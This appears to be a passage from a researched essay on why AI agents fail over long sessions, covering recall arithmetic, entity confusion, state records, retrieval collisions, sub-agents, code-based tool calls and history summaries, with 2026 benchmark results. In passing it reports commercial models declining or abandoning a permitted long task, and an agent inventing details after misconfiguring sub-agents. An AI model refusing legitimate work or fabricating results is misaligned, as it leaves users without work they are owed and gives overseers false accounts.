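An average can also hide one fact that the agent recalls unreliably. An agent that always recalls 49 facts and recalls the fiftieth half the time has an average recall of 99 percent, but still fails half of the decisions that need all 50. A reliability test should therefore score complete decisions as well as single questions.

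If each decision depends on m facts and at most a share ε of decisions may fail, a recall rate of 1 − ε/m for each fact is enough, regardless of how the errors are correlated. For 50 facts and a 5 percent failure rate, that is 99.9 percent. Confirming this rate with 95 percent confidence would require about 3,000 independent test questions with no errors.

### Load and the number of steps

The pⁿ rule for a task of n steps assumes that per-step reliability stays the same. Suppose instead that recall falls with K, the number of live entities (those the agent may still have to act on):

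r(K) = 1/(1 + (K/K₅₀)^b)

Recall is 50 percent at K₅₀, and b sets how steeply it falls. If each step needs one lookup, errors are independent and nothing else goes wrong, the agent completes n steps with probability r(K)ⁿ. With K₅₀ = 100 and b = 1.5, chosen only for illustration, the results are:

| Live entities | Recall per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9% | 80% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 54% |
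| 20 | 91.8% | 18% |
| 40 | 79.8% | 1% |

Going from 10 to 20 entities lowers recall by only 5 percentage points but cuts the success rate by two thirds. While recall is high, doubling the entities lowers success about as much as taking 2.8 times as many steps (2^b, with b = 1.5). For an agent with 20 entities, halving the entities would therefore raise success to 54 percent, while halving the steps would raise it to only 42 percent. If b were below 1, halving the steps would help more.

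A high K₅₀ can give a false sense of safety. To succeed 90 percent of the time over 20 steps, the agent needs 99.5 percent recall at each step, which limits it to three live entities in this example. Success also depends on the steepness, b. With the same K₅₀ but b = 1, the success rate with ten entities would be 15 percent instead of 54 percent.

The formula has the same form as the curve Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted, but their models had at most 3 billion parameters and their longest lists had 64 pairs. None of their twelve models recalled even a single pair more than 99 percent of the time, so none would reach 99.5 percent with any number of entities.

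Frontier models have far higher limits when the question names the fact clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 99 percent recall on Zahn and Chana's list of 7,000 facts. If b were 1.5, that would imply a K₅₀ of about 150,000, and having 20 customers instead of 10 would make almost no difference. An agent built on such a model is more likely to fail because of a vague request, an outdated value or its own earlier mistake.

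### What to report besides total tokens

A score at 128,000 tokens reveals little about the cause of a decline, because longer sessions usually also contain more entities, more similar names and more updates. For example, *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), a test of agents, kept each task's instructions the same but enlarged the data that the agent had to explore from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96 to 15 percent, and GPT-5.2's from 72 to 21 percent. The extra tokens came from additional courses, emails, products and similar items, so the number of entities grew along with the text.

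In one LOCA-bench run, an agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. This would be entity confusion if 2.46 was another machine's reading, or fabrication if no machine had that reading.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the effects of length and competing content separately in five models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about that code. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96 percent of the questions correctly at up to 32,000 tokens when the filler was random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence, but 11 to 21 percent when similar statements filled the same space.

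Most of this loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models scored 97 to 100 percent without such statements and 25 to 52 percent with at least one. Codes for other things did little harm. When Liu added up to five, their number explained less than 0.3 percent of the variance in the loss.

The test itself causes part of the effect of rival codes, because nothing in the texts indicates which of the river's codes is correct and even a perfect reader could only guess. Liu's results therefore overstate the harm when the order of updates settles the answer. They still show why updates need a separate count, since one customer with 46 successive addresses is a different load from 46 customers with one address each.

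Length alone also did little harm to simple recall in larger models. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, answered 98 to 100 percent of recall questions correctly at up to 64,000 tokens. But the kind of filler matters. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, Liu found that 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59 to 36 percent, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5 percent.

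Similarity also needs its own measure. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) provides a useful design. Every text contains 300 records padded to a fixed length, and only the similarity between the target's name and the other records' names changes. The paper measures similarity as the share of three-letter sequences that two names have in common, which anyone can calculate without access to the model.

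For open models, attention may predict errors better than text length does. Liu measured how much attention eight heads gave to the correct statement. The logarithm of this amount explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in the loss, while the logarithm of text length explained 2 to 8 percent. Liu did not change the attention, so the result does not prove that attention causes the errors.

### Identifiers and smaller units

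When a model has to find a record by its place in a list, an imprecise representation of position can lead it to the wrong one. A stable identifier, such as an order number, gives the model something to match directly. Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, tested this with open models that repeated a simple operation on every line of a long list. Removing the line numbers at 128,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 64 percent for sorting codes, 66 percent for looking up variables and 16 percent for arithmetic, relative to the numbered lists.

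Part of this drop comes from the scoring. Without line numbers, Willette and colleagues matched answers to records by their order, so one skipped line could make every later answer count as wrong. Similarly, if an agent fills in a ledger by position, one omission would assign every later amount to the wrong customer.

Splitting long tasks into small, simple parts should also help. In tests by Willette and colleagues, average accuracy fell by 63 percent as combined input and output grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The accuracy of the best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 91 to 55 percent, and it completed only 17 percent of the longest documents without an error. Willette and colleagues recommend splitting tasks this way but did not test how well it works. They also turned off written reasoning where they could and excluded commercial models, which often declined the task or stopped early.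 Any benefit for frontier agents is therefore an extrapolation.

### A checked record of current facts

To stop an agent from using outdated values, a system can keep the current facts in a separate record and update it after each step. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built such a system, PoS, in *Beyond Memory*. Its record lists the relevant entities, their current states and the relations between them, along with what the agent still has to learn or do.

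After each action, the model proposes an update to the record. A separate step checks for contradictions within the record and between the record and what the agent has observed, and the model corrects the update before saving it. The agent then chooses its next action based on this record. PoS also detects when the agent has stopped making progress and steers it away from repeating the same actions.

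Luo and colleagues tested PoS with Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 on four benchmarks, and it beat the full history in all twelve combinations. On LOCA-bench, the gains depended on checking the updates:

| Model | Full history | PoS | PoS without the consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6% | 56.4% | 44.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.7% | 74.3% | 67.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9% | 70.9% | 62.7% |

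Without the check, the record did about as well as the full history, so writing down the facts was not enough by itself. This is stronger evidence about current agents than recall tests on small models. However, in a test of diagnosing software failures, PoS used five times as many tokens as the agent with the full history, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. The record also shows the model current values directly, much as restating a value near the question did in Karim and colleagues' tests.

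### Searching a store of similar records

Many agents keep notes outside the context window and search them when needed. If several notes mention the same name, the search may return the wrong one before the model reads anything. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) measured this with groups of up to 16 notes that all contained the name in the question. A keyword search can't use the name to tell K such notes apart, so it should rank the right one first only 1/K of the time.

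Deng then added embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. With 16 notes, the right note came first only about one time in five at best, about 14 percentage points above the expected 6 percent. Some of this difficulty may come from ambiguous questions, because the notes in Deng's template give different answers to the same question. A larger embedding model improved results by 8 to 14 points for questions about projects but worsened them for questions about tools and technical facts.

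The search also had trouble with more natural data. On 500 questions about past conversations, it ranked a relevant session first 81 percent of the time, but only 37 percent when the question concerned a user's preference. A relevant session was among the top ten results 93 percent of the time. Passing all ten to the model would make it more likely to receive the right session, but would also give it up to nine others that it could confuse with the right one.

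These results describe the search software, so a stronger language model would not necessarily improve them. Filtering by a unique customer number before searching should prevent mix-ups between customers with the same name, though Deng did not test this. The filter would not help the agent choose between an old note and a new one about the same customer.

### Separate contexts

Giving each agent fewer customers should reduce competition between the customers' representations. In the illustrative calculation, one agent with 20 customers completes 20 steps 18 percent of the time. Four agents with five customers each would complete the same 20 steps 80 percent of the time if every handover were correct. If each of the four handovers has a 95 percent chance of being correct, the figure falls to 65 percent.

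Real tasks differ in how easily they split. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, compared a single agent with three existing multi-agent methods and with their own method, SAIGE. SAIGE starts a new agent only where it expects a single link between two parts of the task. The scores with GPT-5.6 Luna were:

| Type of task | One agent | Existing multi-agent methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
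| Command-line work | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| Building a code project | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

The single agent did best on the first two types of task, in which later steps depend closely on earlier ones, and SAIGE did best on the other two. Results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro were similar. Orders from different customers should usually be easy to split, unless they draw on the same stock or budget.

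A new agent also needs the right information and tools. On 50 tasks in *AOrchestra* (2026), agents given a relevant selection of the history did better than those given either an instruction alone or the whole history. Zeng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's success rate at 128,000 tokens fell from 34.0 to 26.7 percent when it ran in a framework that offered sub-agents. In some runs, it started sub-agents without the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself and invented some of the details.

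Other results are less certain. In *RobotUse* (2026), a robot-control system with sub-agents succeeded in 45.0 percent of 120 episodes, compared with 40.8 percent for one continuous conversation, a difference of only five episodes. In *CORPGEN*, Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) report that one agent's completion rate fell from 16.7 to 8.7 percent as the number of concurrent tasks rose from about 12 to 46, so it completed roughly two tasks at the lower load and four at the higher. Their remedy included separate contexts, but they did not test these alone, and the largest gain came from reusing demonstrations of successful work.

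Separate contexts do not prevent every mix-up between similar names. In an example from *PARSER* (2026), one sub-agent answered a question about the aircraft *L'Oiseau Blanc* with the painter of *L'Oiseau bleu*. The lead agent rejected this answer after comparing it with the other sub-agents' findings.

### Written reasoning and program code

Written reasoning greatly helped GPT-5.2 in single-question tests but rarely helped models find the latest of many values. Evidence from long agent tasks is limited. Zeng and colleagues removed the agents' earlier written reasoning from long sessions. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 21.3 to 28.0 percent, while GPT-5.2's fell from 38.7 to 37.3 percent. The experiment tests whether old reasoning remains useful later, but not whether it helped when the model wrote it.

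Program code gave larger and more consistent gains. Instead of calling tools one at a time, the model writes a program that calls them and returns only the final result. The model therefore doesn't have to read most of the competing records. At 128,000 tokens, the success rates on LOCA-bench were:

| Model | Separate tool calls | Tool calls through code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 49.3% |
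| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.7% | 24.0% |

Opus 4.5 reached 49.3 percent with Anthropic's own version of the method. The benchmark has 75 tasks at each length, so GPT-5.2's gain is eight tasks, but all four models improved.

Less confusion is only one possible reason. A program can also fetch every page of a catalogue, but one agent that didn't use this method stopped after the first 100 of more than 200 products. Code can introduce mistakes too. For example, a script in Froger and colleagues' study stopped after 130 contacts.

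### Summaries of the history

When a session becomes too long, many systems replace its older part with a model-written summary. Summarizing removes competing details but can also attach a fact to the wrong person. In a case from *Slipstream* (2026), an agent correctly identified a sideshow performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary replaced him with Jeffrey Hudson, and the agent then searched for the wrong man.

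Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, compared summaries with the full history on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks:

| Model and benchmark | Full history | Summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 84.1% | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| MiniMax-M3, AppWorld | 85.3% | 74.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OfficeBench | 82.1% | 78.9% | 80.0% |
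| MiniMax-M3, OfficeBench | 82.1% | 84.2% | 83.2% |

Summaries lowered success in three of the four cases. They also made results less consistent. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 78.6 percent of the AppWorld tasks in all three attempts with the full history, but 64.3 percent with summaries.

Many errors came from plans that the summarising model had added. In 29 of 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary, and in most cases nothing in the apps' output supported that entry. In one run, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. In the summary, this became an instruction to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found. Leaving out entries without a source, as the pruned summaries do, recovered much of the loss on AppWorld.

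These histories were short, peaking at 7,000 to 14,000 tokens on average. The comparison therefore shows that summarising can lower performance, but not how much it can help when the full history is very long. Luo and colleagues' results on LOCA-bench cover lengths of up to 256,000 tokens and vary by method. ACON, which compresses the history once it passes a set length, scored 1 to 6 points higher than using the full history, and its score fell more slowly as the context grew. PACE, which keeps more detail from the parts of the history predicted to be more relevant to the next action, scored 25 to 28 points lower than using the full history.

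Dropping old turns can work as well as summarising them. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, found this with MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld when the agent could keep 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. At the tightest limit, however, summarising scored 72.8 percent and dropping old turns scored 42.2 percent. Agents in AppWorld can look up lost information again, but a customer-service agent may not be able to recover an address that the customer gave only once.

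When to replace parts of an agent's history also matters. *StateComp* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced them only once the agent's current state showed that this was safe, which cut token use by 52 percent without lowering performance.
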